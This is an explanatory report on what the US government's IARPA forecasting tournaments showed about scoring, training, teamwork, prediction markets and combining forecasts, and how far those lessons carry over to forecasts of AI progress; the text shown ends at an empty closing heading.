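# What government forecasting tournaments teach about judging forecasts of AI progress and risk

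## The government tournaments and how they scored forecasts

A forecasting tournament is a contest in which people assign probabilities to future events and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. Between 2011 and 2020, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research funding agency of the US intelligence community, paid for a series of very large tournaments. Thousands of volunteers, some of whom worked with machine models in the later rounds, estimated the chances of elections, wars, debt defaults and epidemics. Researchers drew findings from these contests about who forecasts well and how best to combine many opinions. Those findings now serve as a guide to forecasts of a different kind, about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will improve and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Whether they are suited to that use depends partly on the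 tournaments' questions and scoring rules.

### Why the intelligence community wanted numbers

Intelligence analysts have usually expressed uncertainty in words. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) retells the best-known cautionary case. In 1961 President Kennedy asked the joint chiefs of staff to assess a plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. The chiefs thought the odds of success were roughly 30%, but wrote that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, the report's author, later said that they had expected readers to take this as "not too good". Kennedy allegedly read it more optimistically. The story cannot show that a number would have stopped the invasion, but the ambiguity of such phrases is well documented. When psychologists asked people to translate the word "possible" into a probability,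 the middle half of the answers spanned as much as 43 percentage points. "A good chance" of being assaulted sounded more likely to most people than "a good chance" of rain.

Vague wording also protects the person who uses it. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) points out that "might happen" can mean 10% or 90% depending on context, so no outcome can show it to be wrong. A forecaster whose prediction seems to have failed can always say that the event nearly happened, or that it still will. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, had already tried to get precise forecasts from experts. His 2005 book reported about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists, who struggled to beat even simple statistical models. But that study had no public winners or losers, and Tetlock had to promise the experts anonymity to get them to take part.

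IARPA's call for proposals for its first forecasting program, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (2010), explains that many events that matter to national security have too little data for a statistical forecast and so require judgment. Past research had found that individual experts, and groups of experts deliberating together, did consistently worse than a mathematical combination of many independent judgments. A plain average, the simplest such combination, had proved hard to beat. IARPA wanted to know whether information about the forecasters, such as their past accuracy or their style of thinking, could produce a better one. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) describes the tournament as a response to a National Academy of Sciences report that urged agencies to track the accuracy of their analysts' forecasts, though that report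 came out in 2011 and IARPA had issued its call in June 2010.

### How ACE worked

Five university-based teams competed. Each recruited its own forecasters, ran its own website and chose how to collect and combine opinions, but all answered the same questions, which IARPA selected. Every day each team sent its combined forecasts to an independent evaluator. The benchmark was the unweighted average of the forecasts from a separate group, and IARPA asked the teams to improve on it by 20% in the first year, 35% in the second and 50% in the third. IARPA also ruled out paying forecasters for accuracy.

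The Good Judgment Project, a team led by Tetlock, won. Its volunteers made more than a million forecasts on about 500 questions over four years. To join, they needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) report in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that 83% of the early participants were men, 76% were US citizens and nearly two thirds had some postgraduate training. Volunteers who answered enough questions received $150 at the end of the first year, regardless of accuracy, and they gained status through leader boards. According to the company that grew out of the team, in an account reproduced on the Longterm Wiki, IARPA ended the five-way contest after two years and kept only Good Judgment for the last two.

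Numerical forecasts met some resistance. *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a US government case study, notes that analysts seldom train in quantitative thinking and may be reluctant to give forecasts that can be scored. Anonymity helped by making it less risky to be wrong.

IARPA's *Our Programs* describes three other programs as spin-offs of ACE, although one of them began in the same year as ACE.

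- 2010 to 2015: Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE). IARPA issued the call for proposals in June 2010, the tournaments ran from 2011 to 2015, and IARPA (2017) released the Good Judgment data to the public.
- 2011: Open Source Indicators (OSI). One of the teams involved was the first to alert US health officials to the West African Ebola outbreak of 2014.
- 2016: Crowdsourcing Evidence, Argumentation, Thinking and Evaluation (CREATE), which developed an online platform for reasoning in groups.
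- 2016 to 2020: Hybrid Forecasting Competition (HFC), which joined human forecasters to machine models. IARPA's *Hybrid Forecasting Competition* dates the call for proposals to September 2016 and the end of the research to May 2020.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey begun in 2025, are often discussed alongside the government tournaments, but they belong to a private body, the Forecasting Research Institute. They use ACE's methods and involve some of the same people. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which reanalyzes the ACE data, lists Tetlock under the institute's name. Christopher Karvetski works both at the institute and at Good Judgment Inc, the commercial successor to ACE's winning team.

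### What a scorable forecast needs

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 100% attached to a stated event, usually with a deadline. To score it, the question needs resolution criteria, which are rules set in advance for what counts as a yes. One ACE question asked whether there would be a "significant" outbreak of H5N1 bird flu in China in 2012, and defined "significant" as at least 20 infected people and five casualties. The question opened on 21 February 2012 and was due to close on 30 December, or earlier if such an outbreak occurred. A question resolves when its outcome is known and forecasts on it can be scored.

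The horizon is the time between a forecast and the date the question resolves. It shrinks as that date approaches, so a person who updates an answer every month makes forecasts at several horizons.

In September 2011 ACE asked whether a lethal confrontation involving government forces would take place in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at roughly 20%, which was about the base rate (how often such clashes had occurred in past four-month periods), and lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed. This was sensible, but everyone who did it received a heavy penalty when a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death on 11 December.

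A good forecasting record requires both calibration and discrimination. Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their probabilities imply, so that about one in five of the events they put at 20% happens. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Suppose there are 100 questions and 30 of the events occur. A forecaster who answers 30% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which events are more likely. A second forecaster gives 60% to 40 of the questions, of which 24 come true, and 10% to the other 60, of which 6 come true. The second forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but is far more useful because the forecasts separate the likely events from the unlikely ones.

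### The Brier score and the log score

ACE judged forecasts by the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. For a question with a yes-or-no answer its simplest form is

Brier score = (p − o)²

where p is the probability of yes and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, total confidence in the wrong answer scores 1, and a permanent shrug of 50% scores 0.25.

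Averaged over many questions, the score splits into three parts, as Mellers and colleagues explain in the 2014 paper:

average Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + o̅(1 − o̅)

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the frequencies that followed. Discrimination measures how far the frequencies in the forecaster's probability groups spread out around the overall rate. (The paper calls this "resolution", which is unrelated to a question resolving.) The last term, in which o̅ is the share of events that occurred, depends on the questions and not on the forecaster's skill. In the example above it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which is the first forecaster's whole score. The second forecaster's discrimination is 0.06, which is subtracted to give a score of 0.15.

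The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters do best, in expectation, by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes q and reports p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Only the second term depends on the report, so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. If the penalty were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, without the square, forecasters would have a reason to exaggerate. A person who believed 60% would expect a penalty of 0.48 for reporting 60% but only 0.40 for reporting 100%.

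The main alternative is the log score, the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Written as a penalty, so that lower is again better, it is

log penalty = −ln(p) if the event happens, −ln(1 − p) if it does not

The log score is proper as well, but it treats confident mistakes far more harshly.

| Probability given to what happened | Brier, 0 to 1 scale | Brier, 0 to 2 scale | Log penalty |
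|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 1.62 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 1.96 | 4.61 |

The bottom two rows show how the two rules differ. Giving 1% instead of 10% to something that then happens worsens the Brier score by about a fifth and doubles the log penalty. At 0%, the Brier score reaches its maximum, while the log penalty is infinite. Mellers and colleagues found that the main effects in their experiments held under either rule, so the choice made little practical difference on ACE's questions. It matters much more for rare events, where people may disagree only about whether the probability is 1% or 0.1%.

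ACE refined the method by scoring each question on every day from its release until it expired and averaging the daily scores. If a question stayed open for 100 days and ended in a yes, a forecaster who said 40% for the first 50 days and 90% for the rest would get 0.36 for the first half and 0.01 for the second, an average of 0.185. Forecasters therefore scored better if they reached the right answer earlier.

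### Two scales under one name

The table has two Brier columns because the score has two conventions. ACE used the less familiar one, Brier's original, which adds up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for every possible answer, including "no". If a forecaster gives 60% to an event and it happens, the one-term version gives (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. The original adds the squared gap on the other answer, (0 − 0.4)² = 0.16, for a total of 0.32. With two possible answers, the original score is always double the one-term score, and its scale runs from 0 to 2.

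Even specialists can miscalculate this score. In the 2019 chapter, Mellers and colleagues use the example of a forecaster who gives Bashar al-Assad a 60% chance of remaining president of Syria. They print the two-term sum but give the one-term results, 0.16 if Assad stays and 0.36 if he goes. The correct sums are 0.32 and 0.72. The earlier papers from the same group correctly give 0.125 for a 75% forecast that comes true.

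The slip matters because readers compare scores across studies. In the first two years of ACE, according to the 2015 paper by Mellers and colleagues, the average participant scored 0.30, while spreading the probability evenly over all the answers would have scored 0.53. A reader who mistook 0.30 for a score on the 0 to 1 scale would conclude that these volunteers did worse than a person who says 50% to everything. Halving both scores converts them to that scale, giving 0.15 for the volunteers and about 0.27 for the even spread, so the volunteers did much better. Most recent work uses the 0 to 1 scale, including work by Karvetski and colleagues on the same ACE forecasts.

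Halving only puts the scores in the same units. Timing also has a large effect on them. Untrained volunteers working alone in ACE's first year averaged 0.44 on forecasts made in a question's first week and 0.31 on those made in its last (0.22 and about 0.16 on the shorter scale), so a study that collects forecasts shortly before the answer arrives will seem to have found better forecasters. Some studies leave out days on which a person had no forecast in place, while others fill them in with the typical score of the other participants. ACE's volunteers also picked their own questions, so they could improve their raw scores by choosing easy ones. The Good Judgment researchers dealt with this by comparing each person with others who had answered the same question. Raw scores from different sets of questions are very weak evidence of who is the better forecaster.

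### The kind of question ACE asked

Forecasters answered questions on a wide range of topics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between January and April 2012, whether Moody's would downgrade Greek debt, how low the price of Brent crude would fall, and who would win Taiwan's presidential election. Of the 498 closed questions in the full data set, 368 had two possible answers. Others had several possible answers or a series of date ranges, and some were conditional, such as how likely a North Korean test was if the United Nations did, or did not, extend its sanctions list. The questions also had much in common, and many of ACE's findings may depend on those shared features.

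The tournaments' questions had short horizons. IARPA had asked for problems running from one month to a little over twelve. The 199 questions of the first two years stayed open for between 2 and 418 days, with an average of 102 or 109 days depending on which of the team's papers one reads. The later hybrid program kept to the same range. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) describes a trial with 398 questions that lasted from two weeks to eight months, 87 days on average. Forecasters and researchers learned within a season how accurate the forecasts had been, but these data don't test anyone's ability to forecast ten years ahead.

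The outcomes were also clear. The tournament's organisers wrote in Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions* that this let them say who was right, who was wrong and by how much. But each question had to concern something an outsider could check by a given date, which excludes many of the things policymakers most want to know.

It takes a long series of questions to tell bad judgment from bad luck, because a single surprising event can make careful forecasters score badly. On the question about the China Sea stabbing, teams of forecasters with training in probability averaged 1.44 on the 0 to 2 scale, about what a steady forecast of 15% would have earned. Untrained people working alone did slightly better, at 1.31. Over 199 questions, however, the trained teams did better.

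Lastly, the status quo usually held. Assad was still president at the end of January 2012, North Korea tested nothing that spring, and the UN General Assembly did not recognise a Palestinian state by September 2011. Exceptions included Silvio Berlusconi's resignation as Italian prime minister in November 2011. Metaculus, a public forecasting website with similar questions on a broader mix of subjects, gives a rough sense of the proportions. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) reports that about 31% of 2,005 yes-or-no events listed there in August 2024 occurred. Someone who answered 31% every time would score 0.21 on the shorter scale, better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. A lean towards "no change" therefore improves scores on questions like these even without any real insight, but where change is fast it becomes an error that most forecasters share.

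## Randomised experiments on training, teams and markets

A good score on ACE's questions could come from a good method, keen volunteers or a quiet year in world politics. To separate these causes, the Good Judgment researchers randomly assigned volunteers to different methods and gave them all the same questions. Randomisation made the groups roughly equal in intelligence, enthusiasm and prior knowledge, so any consistent gap between large groups probably came from the methods.

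The first season ran from September 2011 to April 2012 and began with 2,246 people. Mellers and colleagues (2014) describe twelve groups, which combined three kinds of training (none, scenario training or probability training) with four ways of working. People forecast alone, forecast alone but saw the spread of other people's forecasts, worked in a team, or traded in a prediction market. The second season, from June 2012 to April 2013, began with 1,648 people and kept only the most promising methods. The researchers scored the forecasts in all of these experiments on the 0 to 2 Brier scale.

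### Less than an hour of training

The probability module took about 45 minutes online. Its central idea was the reference class, a set of comparable past events whose frequency gives a starting probability. To forecast whether a government will fall within six months, for example, a participant would first look up how often similar governments have fallen in that length of time, and only then consider the latest news. Participants were also advised to average any estimates they could find from models, polls and expert panels, and to extend past trends when a question concerned a continuous quantity. They were warned about overconfidence, favouring evidence for what they already believed, and ignoring base rates.

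Scenario training took about as long. Forecasters learned to imagine a wider range of futures, draw decision trees and check that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes did not add up to more than 100%. They were also warned against predicting too much change.

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang and colleagues, 2016) follows the training experiment through all four seasons. The researchers merged the two modules in the second year and rewrote them in the third under the mnemonic CHAMPS KNOW. CHAMPS stands for comparison classes (also called reference classes), hunting for the right information, adjusting forecasts, mathematical models, post-mortems and selecting the right questions. KNOW covers politics: the power players, the norms of institutions, other perspectives and wildcards. The training never took more than about an hour.

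| Season | Untrained (people) | Probability training (people) | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 0.42 (152) | 0.38 (119) | 10% |
| 2012–13 | 0.39 (194) | 0.34 (205) | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 0.34 (116) | 0.32 (97) | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 0.38 (131) | 0.35 (102) | 7% |

The trained group did better every year, by more than chance would easily explain, but the gain was modest. On a yes-or-no question, improving the score from 0.42 to 0.38 is like always giving the correct answer a 56% probability instead of 54%. The gain was smaller in the last two years, when the training was more elaborate.

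Chang and colleagues counted only people who had answered more than 30 questions in a season, which weakens the randomisation because training might affect who reaches that threshold. In the first season, trained people did attempt fewer questions. The groups that gave probabilities started with an average of 177 members, but the analysis includes 152 untrained people and only 119 with probability training. If the least committed trainees dropped out, those who remained would look better even if they had learned nothing. The 2014 analysis by Mellers and colleagues eases this concern, since it kept nearly everyone and still found a benefit in both of the seasons it covered. The later seasons are weaker tests because returning volunteers had chosen to come back and mostly stayed in their old groups.

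In the fourth year, trained people reported spending 3.7 hours a week on forecasting and writing, against 4.1 for the untrained, so their advantage did not simply come from putting in more hours. In the first year, part of the benefit of training seems to have come from updating each forecast more often, but Mellers and colleagues still found a benefit after adjusting for this.

It is much less clear which parts of the training worked. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick a box for each principle they had used. According to Chang and colleagues, forecasts with "comparison classes" ticked had an average score of 0.17 (lower is better), compared with 0.26 for mathematical models and 0.37 when nothing was ticked. The political principles as a group brought no detectable benefit. But forecasters chose when to tick a box, so these differences may reflect who ticked it and on which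 questions. Forecasts tagged "post-mortem analysis" scored 1.04, probably because people hold post-mortems after something has gone wrong. The experiment therefore supports the module as a whole, but the evidence for comparison classes in particular is correlational.

### Working in teams

Team members exchanged news articles and criticised each other's reasoning on a website, but each still entered a separate forecast. There was good reason to expect these discussions to make the average forecast less accurate. People who work independently make different mistakes, which tend to cancel out in an average, and this benefit is lost if team members all follow one confident colleague.

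In fact the teams did best. People who could see the spread of others' forecasts did better than those who worked entirely alone, and people who could also discuss their reasons did better still. The 2014 paper gives these average scores for people without probability or scenario training in that season:

| | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, alone | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
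| Year 1, in a team | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Year 2, alone | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Year 2, in a team | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

The advantage was largest near the deadline, when there was more news to share. Pharmacy Times' *Teams Better Than Individuals at Intelligence Analysis, Research Finds*, a press report on the researchers' 2015 paper, reports an overall gain of about 10%. Mellers and colleagues wrote in 2019 that teams had outperformed individuals four years in a row.

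Besides talking to each other, team members had lessons in how to explain a forecast, offer constructive criticism and hold evidence to a high standard, and they saw a team score on the leader board. Members who commented more were somewhat more accurate, but keen people may both comment more and forecast better. A committee that meets in person may not get the same benefit. Ungar, Mellors and colleagues (2012), in *The Good Judgment Project*, point out that members posted at different times, which limited the influence of senior or vocal people, and that the study had no face-to-face group for comparison.

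The elite teams were not part of this randomised comparison. After the first season, the researchers took the five most accurate people from each of the twelve groups and put these 60 "superforecasters" into five teams of 12. In the second season they scored 0.25 in a question's first week and 0.07 in its last, far better than ordinary teams. Mellers and colleagues compared the elite teams to a "steroid injection", which may be right. But the researchers did not randomly assign half of the superforecasters to work alone, so we can't tell how much of the lead came from talent and how much from working with other talented people.

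### Markets against scored polls

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose value depends on whether an event happens. Good Judgment gave each trader $10,000 in play money. A contract paid $100 if the event happened and nothing otherwise, so a price of $30 implied a probability of 30%. The researchers also ran what they called a prediction poll, in which they asked people for probabilities, scored each person and combined the answers statistically. Many economists expected the market to be more accurate, because well-informed traders can bet more and those who are often wrong lose money and influence.

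Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested this with more than 2,400 people and 261 questions over two seasons. They randomly assigned people to a market, individual polls or team polls. Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* adds that they had removed the superforecasters beforehand. In both seasons the market price was more accurate than the plain average of the poll forecasts. But team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and people with good records, then recalibrated the result. The polls' lead was largest in the early stages of long questions. Ungar and colleagues had also reported that, in the first season, the market was more accurate than plain team averages but less accurate than the adjusted ones.

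Pavel Atanasov, the lead author, wrote in Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction* that polls had reduced errors by 10 to 20%. The comparison was between a market, which has its own way of weighting opinions, and polls combined with a formula for weighting them. An organisation that simply averages the forecasts it collects should not expect to beat a market.

The polls' lead was smaller in the fourth season. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, compared 430 ordinary forecasters in team polls with 404 in a market on 136 questions. The polls scored 0.203 and the market 0.215, a gap small enough to be chance. (The elite forecasters had their own polls and market that season, but most of them chose their system or stayed with the kind they knew, so theirs was not a randomised comparison.)

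A better market may explain part of the change. In the earlier test traders could deal only with each other, which works badly when few of them are active. The fourth-season market used an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and sets its price by a formula:

price of yes = $100 × e^(y/b) ÷ (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

Here y and n are the numbers of "yes" and "no" shares traded, and b determines how hard it is to move the price. Good Judgment set b at 250, so buying 100 "yes" shares in a new market raised the price from $50 to $59.87. In the third season, the researchers randomly assigned 664 people to the older design and 679 to the market maker, which produced more accurate forecasts over 147 questions, especially those with few traders.

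An organisation can also use both methods. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) found in *Are markets more accurate than polls?* that combining market prices with people's directly stated beliefs was more accurate than using prices alone. None of these experiments tested a large market with real money at stake, and Atanasov acknowledged that strong financial incentives and thousands of traders might change the result.

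### SciCast, a government market on technology

SciCast was the closest the government programs came to forecasting technology. George Mason University ran this public prediction market for IARPA's Forecasting Science and Technology program (ForeST) from June 2013 to June 2015. It replaced an earlier IARPA-funded market on world events, according to Robin Hanson's *Announcing: SciCast*. Hanson, an economist at the university, had devised the type of market both projects used.

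SciCast had an automated market maker, and people played mainly for points. Unusually, users could link questions. George Mason University's *SciCast Crowdsources Forecasts Science and Technology Events and Innovations* (2014) gives an example in which forecasters linked two questions, so that a rise in the expected loss of honeybee colonies automatically lowered the forecast for the cherry harvest. Such links would be useful for forecasting technology, where one advance often depends on another.

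The sample questions in IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)* include when someone would demonstrate a working graphene nano-antenna and what the consumer version of Google Glass would cost. IEEE Spectrum's *Question Authority* invited readers to forecast robotics, drones, smart cars and exascale computers. The market had more than 10,000 users, but activity was low. Slides from George Mason University (2015) report about 800 questions and 200 forecasts a day, or one forecast per question every four days if all the questions were open at once. Small payments for taking part produced sharp bursts of activity, while badges and thank-you notes had little effect.

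The IARPA fact sheet reports that independent testing found SciCast better than current benchmarks "by up to 40%". This is weak evidence, because "up to" gives the best case rather than the average, and the sheet describes the benchmarks only as forecasting methods from universities, industry and the intelligence community. It counts more than 700 questions but does not give the number that resolved, so readers cannot tell how many outcomes the 40% is based on or compare it with ACE's scores. Users chose to sign up, so SciCast's results are a track record rather than an experiment. Wikipedia's *SciCast* describes the site as on hiatus in January 2016, after it lost its main IARPA funding.

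### What random assignment establishes

The ACE experiments give good evidence that training and teamwork caused better forecasts, on average, among educated volunteers answering short-term questions about world affairs. The evidence on markets is more qualified, because the result depended on how the researchers combined the poll forecasts and which type of market they used.

Random assignment made the groups of forecasters comparable, but IARPA's questions were not a random sample of everything one might want to forecast, and only 85 to 147 resolved each season. More volunteers would have made the estimated effects more precise for those questions, but would not have shown whether the same methods work on other questions.

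AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* warns that the findings may not extend to technological progress or to longer horizons. It adds, however, that the practices are not obviously specific to geopolitics and that people who did well on some kinds of question usually did well on others. That people do well across subjects doesn't show that the same practices work across them, because a good forecaster may do well on a new subject by dropping a rule that no longer fits it.

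### Which lessons suit questions about AI

Much of the training should help with AI questions. Overconfidence is a risk on any subject, frequent updating matters more when news arrives quickly, and averaging several estimates reduces noise. The advice to extend trends in continuous quantities suits benchmark scores, costs and computing power particularly well.

Starting from a reference class is riskier. Suppose that the longest task an AI system can complete has doubled every six months, from one hour to two, four and then eight. A forecaster who averages the past gains of one, two and four hours expects a little over ten hours next time, while one who uses the past growth rate expects sixteen. Both have used a reference class, but the first one's choice will keep producing forecasts that are too low if the trend continues. The problem is worse for yes-or-no questions. When the question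 is whether any system will pass a threshold that none has reached, the number of past successes stays at zero until one succeeds.

Other parts of the advice can add to the error. AI Impacts summarises Philip Tetlock's recipe as starting from the outside view (the reference class) and then adjusting cautiously for the details of the case. When the starting point is far too low, a cautious adjustment leaves the forecast too low. The scenario module's warning against predicting too much change also pushes forecasts lower. If everyone learns the same habits, they will make the same mistake, and averaging their forecasts cannot remove it. Forecasters have in fact tended to underestimate AI progress.

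Steep trends do end, however. A benchmark score cannot go above 100%, and money or electricity may run short. For measured capabilities, it therefore seems better to start from the trend and then use comparable trends as a reference class for how long it might last. Ordinary base rates are still a sensible starting point for whether a legislature will pass an AI bill by a given date or a company will meet an announced launch date, because those questions closely resemble the ones in ACE.

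This advice is a judgment, since none of the ACE experiments tested it on questions about AI. SciCast covered technology but did not randomly assign its users to rival methods. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included AI benchmarks among its 38 resolved questions, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes the tournament's aims as testing whether people with opposing views could persuade each other and whether short-term accuracy was linked to long-term forecasts. A direct test would randomly assign forecasters to start from base rates, to start from trends or to receive no training, and then score them all on the same AI questions. The questions would have to be varied, because a hundred questions about benchmarks might all depend on how quickly the same few models improve.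 Researchers would then learn much less from them than from a hundred questions with separate outcomes.

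## Combining many forecasts into one

In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, team polls beat the market only after the researchers weighted and adjusted the forecasts. Aggregation, or combining many people's forecasts into one, was therefore a large part of what ACE tested. Researchers can easily compare any number of formulas on the same stored forecasts, but this also makes it easy to find one that fits past questions by luck.

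### The rules

Suppose three people put the probability of an event at 70%, 80% and 90%. The mean and the median (the middle forecast) are both 80%. An unusually high or low forecast would pull the mean away from the median, which would hardly change.

The Good Judgment Project's winning rule worked with odds instead. The odds of an event are p ÷ (1 − p), so a probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The log odds are the natural logarithm of that number. They are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it, and they have no upper or lower limit. The rule averages the forecasters' log odds, multiplies the result by an exponent a, and converts it back into a probability:

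combined log odds = a × average of ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

The three forecasts have log odds of 0.85, 1.39 and 2.20, which average 1.48. With a = 1, the combined probability is about 81%. With a = 2, the log odds double to 2.95 and the probability rises to about 95%. Moving a combined probability away from 50% is called extremizing. An exponent below 1 moves it towards 50%.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, applied the same correction to a probability that they had already averaged:

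adjusted probability = pᵃ ÷ (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

With a mean of 80% and a = 2, this gives 94%, almost the same answer. The team's full rule also gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people who had good records or put in more effort. In one version, a forecast lost 40% of its remaining weight each day, so after five days it had about 8% of the weight of a new one. Mellers and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the rule beat the alternatives in all four years.

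### What each step gained

The clearest breakdown comes from the third season, when 535 market traders had to state a probability with each order. Dana and colleagues combined these probabilities on 113 yes-or-no questions, adding one step at a time. They had set the weights and the exponent from earlier seasons, so the rule was not fitted to the answers to these questions.

| Rule | Brier score, 0 to 2 scale |
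|---|---|
| Simple mean of all stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Only the most recent 20% | 0.249 |
| Plus weights for past accuracy and frequent updating | 0.217 |
| Plus extremizing with a = 2 | 0.210 |

The whole rule cut the score by 26%, but extremizing contributed only a tenth of that. Nearly all of the reduction came from discarding stale forecasts and giving accurate forecasters more weight. The worst forecaster got a ten-thousandth of the best one's weight. However, extremizing was applied last, when the earlier steps had probably already made the forecasts bolder. The forecasters had also all seen the same market price, so they had less separate information to pool. Extremizing the price itself brought no improvement.

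Other tests give it a larger role. *Probability Aggregation in Time-Series* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2014) compared several rules on 166 questions, scoring each rule on questions not used to fit it. On the 0 to 1 scale, a moving average of probabilities scored 0.111, and a moving average based on log odds, with fitted exponents, scored 0.102. A more elaborate model that tracked the crowd's belief from day to day scored 0.096. The rules that made bolder forecasts also had less consistent scores. The standard deviation of the daily scores was 0.146 for the plain moving average and 0.199 for the log-odds version, because a bold forecast scores worse when it is wrong.

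Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) found in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* that a log-odds rule with a single fitted number beat several widely used methods on 69 events. Turner, Steyvers and colleagues (2014), a rival ACE team, reached a similar result in *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*. They corrected each person's typical bias and then averaged the forecasts in log odds, which improved on the simple average by 28% and did better on 85% of individual problems.

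The reported gains for the Good Judgment Project as a whole are much larger. Tetlock and colleagues report that its best combined forecasts beat the simple average of untrained people working alone by 60%, and AI Impacts quotes a 78% margin over the official control group in the second year. Those margins include the effects of training, teamwork and selection. Tetlock and colleagues credit the statistical methods with a 35% gain over unweighted averaging.

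The same paper reports that 86.2% of the combined daily forecasts were on the right side of 50%. Extremizing cannot have contributed to this figure, since multiplying log odds by a positive number never moves a forecast across 50%. Forecasts of 51% and 99% count the same in this figure, and each question counts once for every day it stayed open. Always answering "no" is a more natural comparison than a coin toss. It would have been right 69% of the time on the Metaculus questions described earlier, where about 31% of events occurred.

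### Why pushing away from 50% can help

Baron and colleagues were surprised that the best exponent was above 1, because individual people tend to be overconfident. They offer two explanations.

One problem with averaging percentages is that it can pull the combined forecast towards 50%. Suppose the evidence justifies 90%, and two people misjudge it by equal amounts in log odds, one upwards and one downwards. They might say 97.6% and 66.7%. Because percentages stop at 100, the high forecast is only 7.6 points above 90% while the low one is 23.3 points below it, so the mean is only 82%. Averaging the log odds gives 90%, and taking the median of a large group also avoids the problem.

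The other explanation applies to all three kinds of average. A forecaster who has seen only part of the evidence should hold back, because the rest might point the other way. Let L be the log odds that all the available evidence would justify. In Baron and colleagues' model, each person starts from 50% and moves only part of the way, to cL on average, where c is less than 1. If the individual errors cancel, the group's average is also cL. To recover L, one must multiply by

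a = 1 ÷ c

If people typically go half as far as the full evidence would justify, the right exponent is 2. Each forecast can be well calibrated given what that person knew, but the average is still too close to 50% because the group as a whole knew more than any one member.

The right exponent depends on how much information the forecasters share. Suppose the three forecasters all started from 50%, and each then saw an independent piece of evidence. By Bayes' rule, independent evidence multiplies the odds, so someone who had seen all of it would reach 7/3 × 4 × 9 = 84 to 1, or 98.8%. The extremizing rule gives the same result with a = 3, the number of forecasters. If all three had instead read the same report and interpreted it slightly differently, there would be no separate evidence to combine, so the right exponent would be 1 and the combined forecast would stay at 81%. *Modeling Probability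 Forecasts via Information Diversity* presents a general model in which the best amount of extremizing varies with the overlap in forecasters' information.

The ACE data fit this account fairly well. Baron and colleagues split the forecasters on each of 80 yes-or-no questions by self-rated expertise and looked for the exponent that gave the best Brier score.

| Self-rated expertise | Combined by | Best a | Score with a = 1 | Score with best a |
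|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| High | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Low | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Low | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The median needed less adjustment than the mean, as expected if it avoids the distortion near 0% and 100%. Experts' forecasts needed less adjustment than non-experts', presumably because experts had seen more of the evidence. The median beat the mean by about 6% without adjustment, but the mean was better after adjustment.

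These gains are somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose each exponent using the same questions they then scored. They had also excluded one question as a near miss and another as misleading. On the misleading question, the average forecast was on the wrong side of 50%, which is where extremizing does the most damage. For some questions with surprising outcomes, the best exponent was negative, which would have reversed the forecast. The fitted value is therefore a compromise that depends on how often surprises occur. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a forum post, raises the related concern that the exponent is one more number the analyst is free to choose.

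Skilled teams' forecasts needed much less correction. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) found no significant difference among the rules that need no past data when they were applied to superforecasters' forecasts. Simply averaging those forecasts did as well as rules fitted to past results, except shortly before a question resolved. Superforecasters worked in teams and pooled what they found, so their remaining disagreements were probably mostly noise.

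### What averaging leaves behind

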